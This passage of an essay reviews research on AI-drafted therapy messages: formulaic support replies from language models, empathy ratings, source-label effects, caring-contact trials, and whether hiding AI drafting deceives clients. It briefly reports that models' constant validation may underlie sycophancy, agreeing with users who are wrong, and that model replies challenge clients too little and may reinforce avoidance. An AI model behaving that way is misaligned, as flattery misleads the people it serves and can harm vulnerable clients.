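| Information (I) | offers facts or resources | "Anxiety often eases with practice." |
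| Paraphrasing (P) | restates the person's situation or feelings | "You got off when the bus filled up." |
| Reappraisal (R) | suggests another way to see the situation | "Two stops is a beginning." |
| Advice (A) | suggests something to do | "Try a quieter time of day." |
| Self-disclosure | shares a similar experience | "I used to dread crowded trains." |
| Assistance | offers to help in person | "I could ride with you next week." |
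| Questioning | asks about the feeling or situation | "What made it worse?" |

The first study used 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Twenty-seven people with a degree in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and three language models, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each replied to every post. Human raters marked which tactic each phrase used, counting several pieces of advice in a row as one. This turned each reply into a short string of letters, in which the researchers could look for patterns.

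They wrote the patterns as regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text. The opening pattern is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. To see how it works, take this invented reply to Ana, with the codes added:

"I'm so sorry to hear this (X). It makes sense to feel disappointed (V) after getting off when the bus filled up (P). You've shown real courage (E). You might try a quieter time of day (A), since anxiety often eases with practice (I). It's okay to go slowly (V). Try noting how anxious you feel before and after each ride (A)."

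The string is XVPEAIVA, and the pattern works through it from left to right.

1. `^` marks the start of the reply, and `X?` allows one emotional expression there without requiring it. "I'm so sorry to hear this" fills that place.
2. `[PV]+` requires at least one paraphrase or validation and accepts any run of them in any order. It takes in the V and the P.
3. `[XE]?` allows one more emotional expression or one piece of praise, here the line about courage.
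4. `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrasing. It takes in the A and the I and stops at "It's okay to go slowly", because validation is not in this set.

The reply therefore matches, and the pattern covers six of its eight tactics, or 75%. The researchers then added `[VXER]+`, a stretch of comfort or encouragement, and another `[AIP]+`, and the extended pattern covers Ana's whole reply. Their longest pattern adds this pair again, so it describes a message that acknowledges the problem and then alternates between advice and comfort.

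Ruth's original note to Ana about the missed session does not match the pattern. "I was sorry not to see you on Tuesday" is an emotional expression, but "How did the bus ride go?" is a question where the pattern requires a paraphrase or validation.

For the second study, the researchers collected 1,000 more Reddit posts and replies to them from newer models in the same three families. They compared these with the most upvoted human comment of at least 100 words under each post. Since they could not mark almost 4,000 replies by hand, they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, do it. The table shows the share of replies that fit the patterns. The last column shows the average share of a matching reply that the longest pattern covers.

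| Writer | Match the opening pattern | Match the longest pattern | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people with a psychology background | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

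The researchers developed the patterns on the first study's replies, so a good fit there proves little. The second study is a fairer test, and the patterns still fitted most of the models' replies. The opening pattern is loose, because any reply that validates a feeling and then paraphrases the problem matches it. That helps explain why 61% of the people with psychology training also matched it. The longer pattern distinguishes models from people better, fitting 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study but only 40% of the human ones.

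The gap between models and Reddit commenters is less informative about therapists, who seldom write to clients about their own experiences. Of the commenters, 68% described an experience of their own. The patterns don't include self-disclosure, so a comment that opens with "this happened to me too" cannot match any of them. The people with psychology training are a closer comparison, since 17% of their replies contained self-disclosure.

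Even that comparison is not quite like for like. The researchers asked the people to write as a close friend, at any length, and told the models to write as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words. Some of the uniformity may come from that instruction. The human figures also pool the work of 27 writers, whereas each model is in effect a single writer. One therapist's messages might look formulaic too if someone coded a hundred of them. But models from three different developers used nearly the same formula, so a client who moved to another service could encounter it there too.

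Newer models may depend on it less. Qwen3 matched far less often than Qwen2.5, and advice appeared in 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies but only 55% of GPT-4o's. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test models that remember earlier conversations or are told to write in a particular person's manner. They describe their result as a baseline, and a service that gives its model good instructions and the client's earlier messages could probably do better.

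Every model paraphrased the post in at least 95% of its replies, so a reply to Ana would mention the bus and the crowd, and perhaps the sister. But in the first study, no model asked a question in more than 11% of its replies, and none ever offered an experience of its own. A reply can restate everything Ana wrote without including a question about what she left out. How often models ask questions depends on the task, though. They ask few when they have to write one complete supportive message, but on the Indian crisis line, counsellors often had to cut questions from the copilot's drafts.

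The constant validation may also explain why some drafts go along with a client who needs to be challenged. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the formula may be one source of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

A client may not notice any of this in a single message. The researchers expect clients to notice the rhythm after several, and some clients assume formulaic replies were written by AI. In most experiments, each person rates one reply to a stranger's problem, so these studies cannot measure the effect of getting a message with the same structure every week.

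### What clinicians noticed in online therapy

Guided online therapy is a natural place for AI drafts because therapists there spend much of their time writing. Lamm (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, tested drafts for a Danish programme that treats functional somatic disorder, in which persistent physical symptoms disrupt a person's life and are not better explained by another diagnosis. The researchers invented five client messages typical of the programme. Four psychologists who had worked in the programme wrote one set of replies. They had up to 30 minutes for each reply and took a median of 18. Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download and run, wrote the other set from the same summary of the treatment. The researchers ran it on their own computers, as a clinic with confidential messages might, and used its first attempt each time.

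54 clinicians, mostly from Denmark and Sweden, rated the replies without knowing which were written by the model and which by psychologists. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's replies averaged 4.00 for overall quality and the psychologists' 3.96. The psychologists scored slightly higher on helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85) and the model scored higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08). Only the empathy difference was statistically clear, and Lamm considers even that too small to mean much.

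The raters also guessed the source of each reply, correctly identifying 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's, where chance would give 50%. Many said they had recognised the human replies by their informal or uneven style. Polish was a weaker clue to the model's replies, perhaps because experienced therapists can also write polished prose.

Thirty of the raters added comments, which suggest a loss for clients that the scores do not show. They described the model's replies as well written and structured, but also as generic, impersonal and detached from the message they answered. Some found the empathy excessive, and several thought the replies challenged the client too little and might reinforce avoidance. These raters called the psychologists' replies wordier and less tidy, but more concrete and better at combining sympathy with a push towards change.

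The mismatch may arise because a single question about "overall quality" is too coarse to show that a reply is bland. People are also more likely to comment when something bothers them, so the comments may overstate the faults. But the complaints fit what Gueorguieva and colleagues found using an entirely different method, and readers can rate a reply highly because it is comforting, even when it is too comforting to challenge anyone.

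Some features of the experiment favoured either the psychologists or the model. The psychologists wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, while the model wrote in English directly. The translation may have blurred the tone of the human replies, or made them easier to spot. The model was an older, compressed one. It was told to be professional, empathic and helpful, but was not told to challenge the client. A newer model with better instructions might well do so, but five messages would be too few to show that it does so reliably.

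The design also removed a therapist's usual advantage of knowing the client. The clients were fictional, so the psychologists, like the model, knew only a few basic facts about them. The experiment therefore compared how well each could respond to one message from a stranger. A therapist who has read a client's exercises for six weeks knows which kind of encouragement the client ignores. The raters were clinicians rather than clients, who might care less about being challenged, or more about warmth.

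### When standard wording works

Form messages often do reasonably well, which suggests that personal wording doesn't always matter. The best-known examples are caring contacts. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* describes how Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom wrote to high-risk adults who had left a psychiatric hospital and refused further treatment or dropped out of it. The letters expressed concern and made no requests, not even that the recipients look after themselves. Fewer of those who received letters died by suicide. In *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues call the method one of the few shown to prevent suicide deaths.

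But those early letters were personalised, so they are only partial evidence for standard text. Services have since moved to cheaper formats. *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt* describes the change from typewritten letters to postcards, emails and text messages.

The later results are less impressive. According to *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students*, some data show fewer self-reported suicide attempts after a year, but the evidence on deaths and on hospital visits for self-harm is mixed. Penn State describes a trial with American soldiers and marines in which caring contacts made no difference to the two main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and suicide-risk incidents. But the group that received them had lower odds of any suicidal thoughts during the study, and fewer suicide attempts.

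Two meta-analyses from March 2026 pool trials of the wider group of brief interventions used after a suicidal crisis. *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 trials of interventions that began within a month of self-harm. In the seven trials of "brief intervention and contact" with more than 12 months of follow-up, the odds of dying by suicide were about a third of those under usual care (odds ratio 0.34). The estimate is uncertain, and the researchers calculate that a future trial could plausibly find no benefit. They found no significant reduction in repeated self-harm.

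Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) found fewer repeat attempts across 23 trials (odds ratio 0.72) in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, but the result was no longer significant after correcting for studies that may be missing from the literature. Both reviews mix letters and cards with phone calls and meetings, so neither shows what a standard card achieves alone. Homan and colleagues had no separate pooled result for remote contacts. One trial they list tested crisis postcards and found no effect on suicidal behaviour.

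*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of form messages. American veterans who had contacted a crisis line received nine cards over a year with kind wishes, a phone number and a list of places to find help. Each veteran was randomly assigned to receive cards signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran, neither of whom they had met. Among the 94,310 veterans in the main comparison, 7.6% of those whose cards were signed by a clinician attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.4% of those whose cards were signed by a fellow veteran, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 70 people asked the service to stop sending the cards, although some recipients may have thrown them away.

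Reger and colleagues also compared veterans who got the cards with similar veterans from before the scheme began or whose contact details were missing. Suicide attempts were about as common among those who got the cards (7.7%) as among those who did not (7.8%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the cards were associated with greater use of mental health care. The comparison was not randomised, and this result depended heavily on the adjustment. Before it, a smaller share of the card group had used outpatient mental health care, partly because that group had used less of it to begin with. If the adjusted result is right, a standard card from a stranger can prompt some people to get help, even if it does not prevent attempts.

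According to *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes*, researchers often suppose that caring contacts make people feel more connected to others, but there is a gap in the evidence on how they reduce risk. Wording probably makes some difference, and services do work on it. Steinberg, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of caring contacts using patient feedback to reduce suicide‐related outcomes*, had two inpatients and 13 community members help rewrite a hospital's standard messages before 27 people received them after discharge. The *Text2whaiora* messages were also designed with people who had experience of suicide attempts. Such a template may contain more careful thought than a message that a model generates in seconds, although none of that thought is about the particular person who receives it.

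Standard wording has also done well within therapy. Zagorscak, Heinrich and colleagues (2018), in *Benefits of individualized feedback in internet-based interventions for depression*, assigned 1,089 people with mild to moderate depression to the same seven-part online programme. After each part, 555 of them received written feedback from a counsellor and 534 received an automatic standard text. Depression, anxiety and the other outcomes changed by similar amounts in both groups, and the results were still similar a year later. Zagorscak, Heinrich and colleagues (2019) found in *How individuals change during internet‐based interventions for depression* that about 62% of clients in each group improved early, while the rest improved later and less.

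This result is strong because the groups were large and differed only in the feedback, but it does not show that personal feedback is useless. Zagorscak and colleagues describe the counsellors' feedback as "semistandardized", so the trial compared wholly standard text with partly standard text. Clients in both groups could also contact someone if they had a question. More people dropped out with standard feedback, 21.5% against 17.3%, or about 42 more per thousand. A large service would want to know why. Perhaps a few clients needed a sign that somebody was reading, while those who stayed did equally well with either kind of feedback.

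### Why the loss matters in some messages and not others

These cases differ in purpose. A service sends a caring card to let the recipient know that it has not forgotten them and that help is available, and the same words can do that for thousands of people. Much of the feedback in an online programme can also be the same for everyone, such as explaining the next exercise or encouraging the client to continue. But in her message about the bus, Ana mentioned her sister's remark because something about it hurt, and a reply that does not address that hurt misses her point.

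The recipient's expectations also matter. The veterans had never written to the people who signed their cards, so a card could not ignore anything they had said. Someone who describes a bad Thursday to her therapist expects the therapist to read it, and a standard reply suggests that the therapist hasn't. In the German trial, the first two parts of the programme were expressive writing tasks, and a standard answer to something so personal may have put some clients off. The published results do not show whether these were the clients who dropped out.

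Generic wording also loses more in long messages than in short ones. A card with two kind sentences makes few claims about its reader, and a personal version of a short note about next week's appointment would hardly be different. The Danish replies ran to roughly 1,600 characters, whether a psychologist or the model had written them. A reply that long has to say something specific or fill the space with general advice and comfort, which a language model can produce very easily. Long weekly replies also give the client more chances to recognise the formula.

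Standard text is least suitable when a client may be suicidal, because it cannot react to what the client writes. The German researchers admitted only people who were not suicidal. Caring contacts do go to people in great danger, but they add to other care and are never the answer to a message in which someone says they want to die. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016), Tim Althoff, Kevin Clark and Jure Leskovec analysed conversations on a text crisis service and judged counsellors by whether the people who had texted reported feeling better afterwards. The more successful counsellors gave fewer generic, template-like replies and adapted more to how the conversation was going. Nobody assigned counsellors to write in one way or the other, so skill may explain both the varied wording and the better results. Even so, the results suggest caution about reusing a sentence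 that worked in an earlier conversation, which is tempting for a counsellor who has ten similar ones in an evening.

A service might want to combine the two approaches by having a language model write a different caring card for each person, but none of the trials described here tested that. The model would need details from the record of someone's suicidal crisis, and it could get them wrong, as happened with Ana's planned bus ride. Staff and former patients can review a fixed card once before anybody receives it, whereas somebody would have to check each generated card separately. The evidence so far also gives no reason to expect that the extra details would help.

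## Empathy: does it matter who means the words?

Even a reply that fits the client well may lack empathy. Suppose the model drafts a reply to Ana with the right question about her sister's remark, Ruth approves it after a quick look, and Ana feels understood. Some people would say that Ana has received empathy, and others that she has received an imitation. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "empathy".

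### Three things that people call empathy

Empathy can be something the helper feels. Ruth reads that Ana got off the bus when it filled up, imagines standing in that crowd, and wants things to go better for Ana. Psychologists often divide this kind of empathy into parts. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) lists cognitive empathy (understanding what someone thinks and feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring how the person fares).

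Empathy can also be a quality of the words. Anyone can check whether a message names the feeling and takes the problem seriously, without knowing what its writer felt. Gueorguieva and colleagues measured this expressed empathy by counting validations and paraphrases. Perceived empathy is the reader's impression, such as Ana's, that somebody understands her and cares.

The three often occur together, but they don't have to. A therapist who is deeply moved may write a stiff email, and a tired counsellor may write a warm one while thinking about something else. The psychologist Mark Davis complains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that everybody has a definition of empathy and nobody agrees. Davis and colleagues warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

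The debate about AI is prone to confusing perceived empathy with felt empathy. Nearly all the experiments measure perceived empathy, by asking people how empathic a reply seems. The main philosophical objection is that a machine feels no empathy. High ratings don't answer that objection, because a reader can be wrong about what lies behind a message. But people may still find a model's replies empathic even though the model feels nothing.

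### Ratings when readers don't know the source

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, compared replies by therapists and GPT-4 in a way that gave the therapists a fair chance. They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Thirteen professionals, mostly psychologists, worked in two groups, and each had a month to reply to nine scenes, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. Each group then voted for the best replies from the other. The researchers prompted GPT-4 with a description of what makes therapy work and chose the best of its several replies. For each scene, 830 American adults then read either the chosen therapist reply or the chosen GPT-4 reply. They rated it on five statements, for instance that it was caring or that a good therapist would say it, and guessed who had written it.

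Readers did little better than chance at guessing who wrote the replies, recognising the therapists' 56.1% of the time and the model's 51.2%. On a total score from 5 to 35, the model's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' 26.12. Hatch and colleagues call this a large effect (d = 1.63), but it comes to about a third of a point per statement on a seven-point scale, which seems modest. The model's replies were nearly twice as long. In a side analysis, a computer program also scored the model's replies as more empathic. Once the researchers allowed for length and the kinds of words used, that difference shrank from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations and was no longer reliable. The analysis is imprecise because it covered only 36 replies.

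Other researchers have found the same advantage many times. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes in a review of the field, *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), favoured AI, with a pooled difference of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked rating of an AI reply would be higher than one of a human reply about 65% of the time. A separate medical review by Howcroft and colleagues (2025) found an AI advantage in 13 of 15 studies.

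The human competitors were not always strong. In one often-cited comparison, health professionals preferred the chatbot's answers to those of doctors replying to strangers on Reddit 78.6% of the time. But AI has also been rated above trained helpers. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked volunteers from a Toronto crisis line to reply to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. Readers who didn't know the sources rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points more compassionate on a five-point scale. The volunteers did no better than ordinary people whom the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing.

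The crisis volunteers replied only once, to invented people, and could not ask questions, so the task left out much of what they are trained to do. It did test something models do well. The psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's article, compares this to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow at a fair. Individual guesses are far off in different directions, but their average comes close to the truth. A model trained on many people's attempts at comfort similarly smooths out the tactless remarks and odd digressions that spoil individual ones. On Thornton's account, the result is a synthesis of human empathy that doesn't require the model to feel anything.

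### The source label effect

Readers judge a message differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Researchers measure this source label effect by showing people the same text with different labels.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested separately the effects of who wrote a reply and who readers were told wrote it. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives, and 456 of them later read a reply written by either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told each reader that a person or Bing Chat had written it, sometimes falsely. People felt more heard when the AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed it had. In a press release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, Wakslak says that the two effects were similar in size and "essentially cancel each other out".

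A Korean course page on statistics, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Practice in Experiments and Statistical Analysis"), reanalyzes the public data, which lets us see how the cancelling works. The four groups were nearly equal in size. If we treat them as equal, the published sums of squares imply the differences below, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What people rated | AI wrote the reply | Label says AI | Both together |
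|---|---|---|---|
| How accurately the reply captured their situation | +0.70 | −0.34 | +0.36 |
| How heard they felt | +0.60 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| How connected they felt to the responder | +0.67 | −0.96 | −0.28 |

Suppose a person's reply, correctly labelled, scores 5.0 for feeling heard. (The 5.0 is invented, but the differences are from the table.) A reply written by Bing Chat but labelled as a person's would score about 5.6, and the same reply correctly labelled would score about 4.9. Someone who compared only the two correctly labelled replies might conclude that neither the writing nor the label matters, when both do. The two effects can simply be added because the experiment gave no sign that the AI label lowered the scores of one writer's replies more than the other's.

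The label cancels the AI replies' advantage only for feeling heard. Recipients still thought an honestly labelled AI reply captured their situation better than an honestly labelled human reply did, but they felt less connected to the sender. The label reduced their sense that somebody was there the most and their opinion of the text the least.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, tested the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. According to *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, participants in the first study described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed was coming from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all the replies. People who thought the reply was human rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported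 more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across reply lengths, delays and language models.

Rubin and colleagues also found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense because "I'm so sorry, my heart aches for you" is a claim about the writer, and a reader who thinks the writer is a program has reason to disbelieve it. Ana can check a sentence like "You got off when the bus filled up" for herself, because it is about her. A therapist who uses drafts might therefore leave the facts of the message to the model and write any sentence about her own feelings herself, though nobody has tested this.

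Labelling speech as AI-generated also affects how people judge it, even when the speaker is human. In *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, Blake, Berman and Solomon had 300 people listen to two recordings with identical content, both made by a human therapist, but introduced one as AI-generated. Listeners thought the "human" therapist was more empathic and the treatment more credible, and they expected it to work better.

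The readers in Hatch's study showed a similar pattern. The table groups their average scores by who wrote the reply and who they thought wrote it.

| | Reader guessed a therapist | Reader guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist wrote it | 28.80 | 22.74 |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 29.97 | 25.50 |

Here scores differ by 4.5 to 6 points depending on who the reader believed wrote the reply, but by only 1 to 3 points depending on who actually wrote it, so a correctly identified therapist scores well above a correctly identified ChatGPT. But Hatch and colleagues did not assign these beliefs, and some readers may have guessed that a machine wrote a reply because they found it cold. The experiments that assigned the labels don't have this problem, so they are the better guide to the size of the effect of belief.

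### When everyone knows who wrote what

A service that tells clients the truth has to label its replies accurately, so the useful comparison for it is between machine-written replies labelled as machine-written and human-written replies labelled as human-written. The studies conflict on this comparison.

In Ovsyannikova's experiments, the label reduced the AI's lead without removing it. The lead fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points in the experiment with crisis volunteers, and from 0.65 to 0.27 in an earlier one with selected ordinary writers. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose between a human and an AI reply each time and were always told truthfully which was which. In four studies, they rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students had written the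 human replies, but only about 0.2 when the human replies were good ones taken from Ovsyannikova's experiments.

Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain found the reverse in a study that Dolan (2026) reports in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. They gave 84 clinical psychology students in India excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three sessions generated by GPT-4. The students preferred the AI excerpts when nothing was labeled. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred the AI excerpts labeled as human, and when they learned the truth, they preferred the real sessions. The same students rated the excerpts all three times, and by the last round they knew the researchers had misled them, which may have made them more likely to favor the humans. Training to be therapists themselves may have had the same effect.

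The label may matter less in a conversation. Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Assigned Label*, had 187 people talk to a mental health chatbot. Some were told it was an AI and others weren't, and the study found no significant difference in perceived empathy, satisfaction or how much the session helped. They caution that this isn't evidence of no effect, because they never checked what participants believed, and some in the unlabelled group may have guessed that they were talking to a chatbot. Participants' prior acceptance of AI predicted their ratings better than the label did, and Yin and colleagues also found a smaller penalty among people who felt positive about AI. If people become more positive about AI as they get used to it, the penalty may shrink, although wider use also gives them more reason to suspect that a machine wrote any given message.

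Few of the people in these experiments were clients. Only 18% of Hatch's readers had ever been in couple therapy, and the readers in Ovsyannikova's experiments judged replies to other people's problems. Yin and Rubin came closer to therapy because their participants received replies about their own lives, but those replies came from strangers with whom they had no ongoing relationship. Almost everybody read only one message per problem.

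These studies are a limited guide to Ruth and Ana because the human in them is a stranger, and Ana may value a plain sentence from Ruth more than a beautiful one from a stranger. The label could also do more damage than in the experiments, because Ana would lose the belief that Ruth had written to her, whereas Yin's participants lost only the belief that somebody had written to them. Or it could do less, because Ana has other reasons to trust Ruth, and experiments with strangers can't settle which is more likely.

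### Is empathy worth anything if nobody feels it?

In 2022, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued that a system without emotions cannot truly empathise. In a 2023 commentary, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry gave a reason why this should matter to the person receiving the message. As Wenger and colleagues describe Perry's argument, empathy takes effort, and that effort shows recipients that they are important to the person making it.

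Ruth has other clients and limited time in the evening. When she spends a minute thinking about Ana's bus ride, she can't spend it on anyone else, so Ana can infer that Ruth considers her worth the time. A model can write to Ana and a million others at once. Its message may be as kind as Ruth's and describe the problem more accurately, but Ana can't infer anything about her own importance from receiving it.

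*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people use empathy to judge how close a relationship is and whether the other person is likely to stand by them later, and that empathy no longer helps them do so when it becomes easy to produce, automated or outsourced. For example, if a friend sits up with you after a funeral, you learn that you can probably rely on them next time. The paper offers this to explain why people rate empathy lower when they believe an AI has edited it, even when a person sent it.

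Michael Inzlicht and colleagues argue in their 2024 article *In praise of empathic AI* that what matters is whether the person who needs comfort ends up feeling understood and cared for, and that debating whether the empathy is "real" distracts from this. Human empathy also has faults that its defenders tend to leave out. People get tired of it, avoid it because it is hard work, and give more of it to those who resemble them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* calls human empathy "exclusive and potentially divisive", whereas an AI's would be tireless. Many people who write to a helpline at three in the morning have no attentive friend to turn to instead.

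The two sides don't disagree much about the findings, though each can use them against the other. Perry and Inzlicht both worked on the review by Ong and colleagues, and Perry edited the collection *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with C. Daryl Cameron, who co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*.

Wenger and colleagues found that the more effort people thought had gone into a reply, the more heard they felt, which supports Perry. But in all four studies, people thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that they may have been judging how much effort the reply would have taken a person. It may also not have occurred to them that a model writes without effort. A careful-looking message therefore no longer shows that anyone took care over it. Inzlicht's side can say that recipients benefit from apparent effort even when nobody has made any. Perry's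 side can answer that apparent effort will then lose its meaning, and people will eventually stop trusting it. Perry says in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, from British Friends of the Hebrew University, that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow".

People's choices give Perry's side some support. Wenger's participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, although they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose them. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, Rubin's participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot's was available immediately. Such people seem to want something besides a well-written reply. But the preference was far from unanimous, and in two of Wenger's studies a quarter of participants mostly chose the AI.

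The source label effect is a problem for the view that only the recipient's feelings count, because if people feel less heard when they learn that a machine wrote to them, the source matters by that standard. A defender of that view can reply that the effect is a prejudice that will fade with experience, and some of it may be. But Reis, Reis and Kunde, whose experiment with medical advice is described below, found that an AI label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability but not of clarity. People who disliked AI in general would probably have rated everything lower. These readers seem to have held the more specific view that a machine can explain clearly but can't care, and they were right about caring.

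Comfort is also a poor measure of success in therapy, because the message that pleases Ana most may be one that lets her avoid the bus. Ong tells the Association for Psychological Science that human connection requires exposure to disagreement. If the goal is for Ana to be doing well a year from now, anyone who argues for comfort has to accept some messages that she would rate lower on the day she gets them.

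Perry's argument also has a weak point in therapy. Ana's therapist is paid to see her on Tuesdays, whether or not she finds Ana interesting, so her attention is weaker evidence than a friend's would be that Ana matters to her. But being paid doesn't make her attention any less limited, and clients who know they are paying for the hour still mind when the therapist looks at the clock.

The remaining disagreement is about whether Ana receives more when Ruth thinks about her for a minute before writing than when nobody thinks about her, if the words and her relief are the same both times. Perry's side would say she does, even if she never finds out, and Inzlicht's would say she receives the same. No rating experiment can decide this, because the ratings in the two cases are equal by design. In therapy, however, the two cases rarely stay equal for long. If Ruth thought about the sister's remark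 on Thursday, she can ask about it on Tuesday, but if nobody did, Ana may have to explain it again to someone who has apparently already answered her. So even a therapist who cares only about results has a reason to read clients' messages and think about them.

### What approving a draft adds

A therapist can mean words she didn't write, and she can give a client the limited attention that Perry values without writing the reply herself. If Ruth reads Ana's message slowly, remembers the father's phrase about exams and feels sorry before she accepts a draft, Ana has had that attention. A therapist who doesn't write well, or who works in her second language, might express more of what she feels with a draft than she could alone.

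If Ruth approves the draft as quickly as Sharma's eye surgeons approved the ones they left unchanged, Ana has received very little empathy from her. The draft may even remove an occasion for empathy, because a therapist who has to answer "my sister said at least I tried" must first work out what hurt, and a finished reply lets her skip that. Ana can still infer from the approval that Ruth will be there on Tuesday, but she would have known that from the appointment book.

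A therapist who approves a draft may have everything Perry asks for or almost none of it. Requiring therapists to review drafts therefore can't guarantee that Ruth was moved, or even interested.

Readers don't give much credit for human involvement. When they don't know AI was involved, combining a person with AI can help. Hatch and colleagues describe HAILEY, an AI assistant that suggested improvements to peer supporters' messages. Judges rated 63.3% of the assisted messages as at least as empathic as those written without it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested what happens when readers are told about AI involvement. They showed 2,280 people questions and answers on four medical topics, including agoraphobia, a fear of places such as crowded buses. Some participants read that a doctor had written the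 answers, some that an AI chatbot had, and some that a doctor had revised and supplemented a chatbot's answers.

People rated answers labelled as a doctor's slightly more empathic than those labelled as a chatbot's (a difference of 0.27 standard deviations in the first study). Answers labelled as a chatbot's but revised by a doctor scored no higher than those labelled as the chatbot's alone. The participants imagined being patients of an unknown doctor on a website, and a client who knows her therapist may value the therapist's part in a draft more. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted the combination of doctor and chatbot more when assured that humans would make the final decision.

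All the participants read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited. They gave the answers lower ratings for empathy when the label truthfully credited both than when it falsely credited the doctor alone.

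## Deception: when silence about a message's origin misleads

If clients think less of a message once they know that AI helped write it, a therapist who drafts with AI has a motive not to tell them, and she may feel that saying nothing can't be dishonest. Philosophers disagree about when silence deceives, and much of their disagreement applies directly to messages like Ruth's.

### Lying, misleading and saying nothing

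The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978), a standard work on the ethics of lying, relies on nearly the same definition, as Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*.

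Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. In Fullinwider's example, a patient asks about some test results, and a cheerful-looking doctor truthfully answers that they will arrive tomorrow. The doctor already has early signs that the news is bad, so the cheerful manner deceives the patient. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed in causing a false belief. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and uses "mislead" more widely, to include causing them by accident.

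Suppose Ruth typed one line of instructions, glanced at the model's draft and sent it to Ana unchanged. The table sorts some of the things Ruth might do next.

| What happens | Does Ruth lie? | Does she deceive Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks, "Did you write this?" and Ruth says, "Yes, every word." | yes | yes, if Ana believes her |
| Ana asks, and Ruth truthfully says, "I was answering messages until nine last night." | no | yes, if Ruth wants Ana to conclude that she wrote it, and Ana does |
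| Ana asks, and Ruth says, "What makes you ask?" and moves on | no | yes, on the same conditions |
| Ana doesn't ask, and Ruth deletes the line "drafted with AI" that her software adds | no | yes, if Ana would otherwise have learned the truth and now believes that Ruth wrote it |
| Ana doesn't ask, and Ruth never mentions it | no, on the traditional definition | philosophers disagree |

A plain "yes" would be harder to classify than "every word". A lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, and Ruth may sincerely think that approving a draft amounts to writing it. People do seem to use the word "write" loosely. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), a paper on AI in schools, cites research by Draxler and colleagues in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. But Ana presumably wants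 to know whether Ruth chose the words, and if Ruth understands that, her "yes" is a lie.

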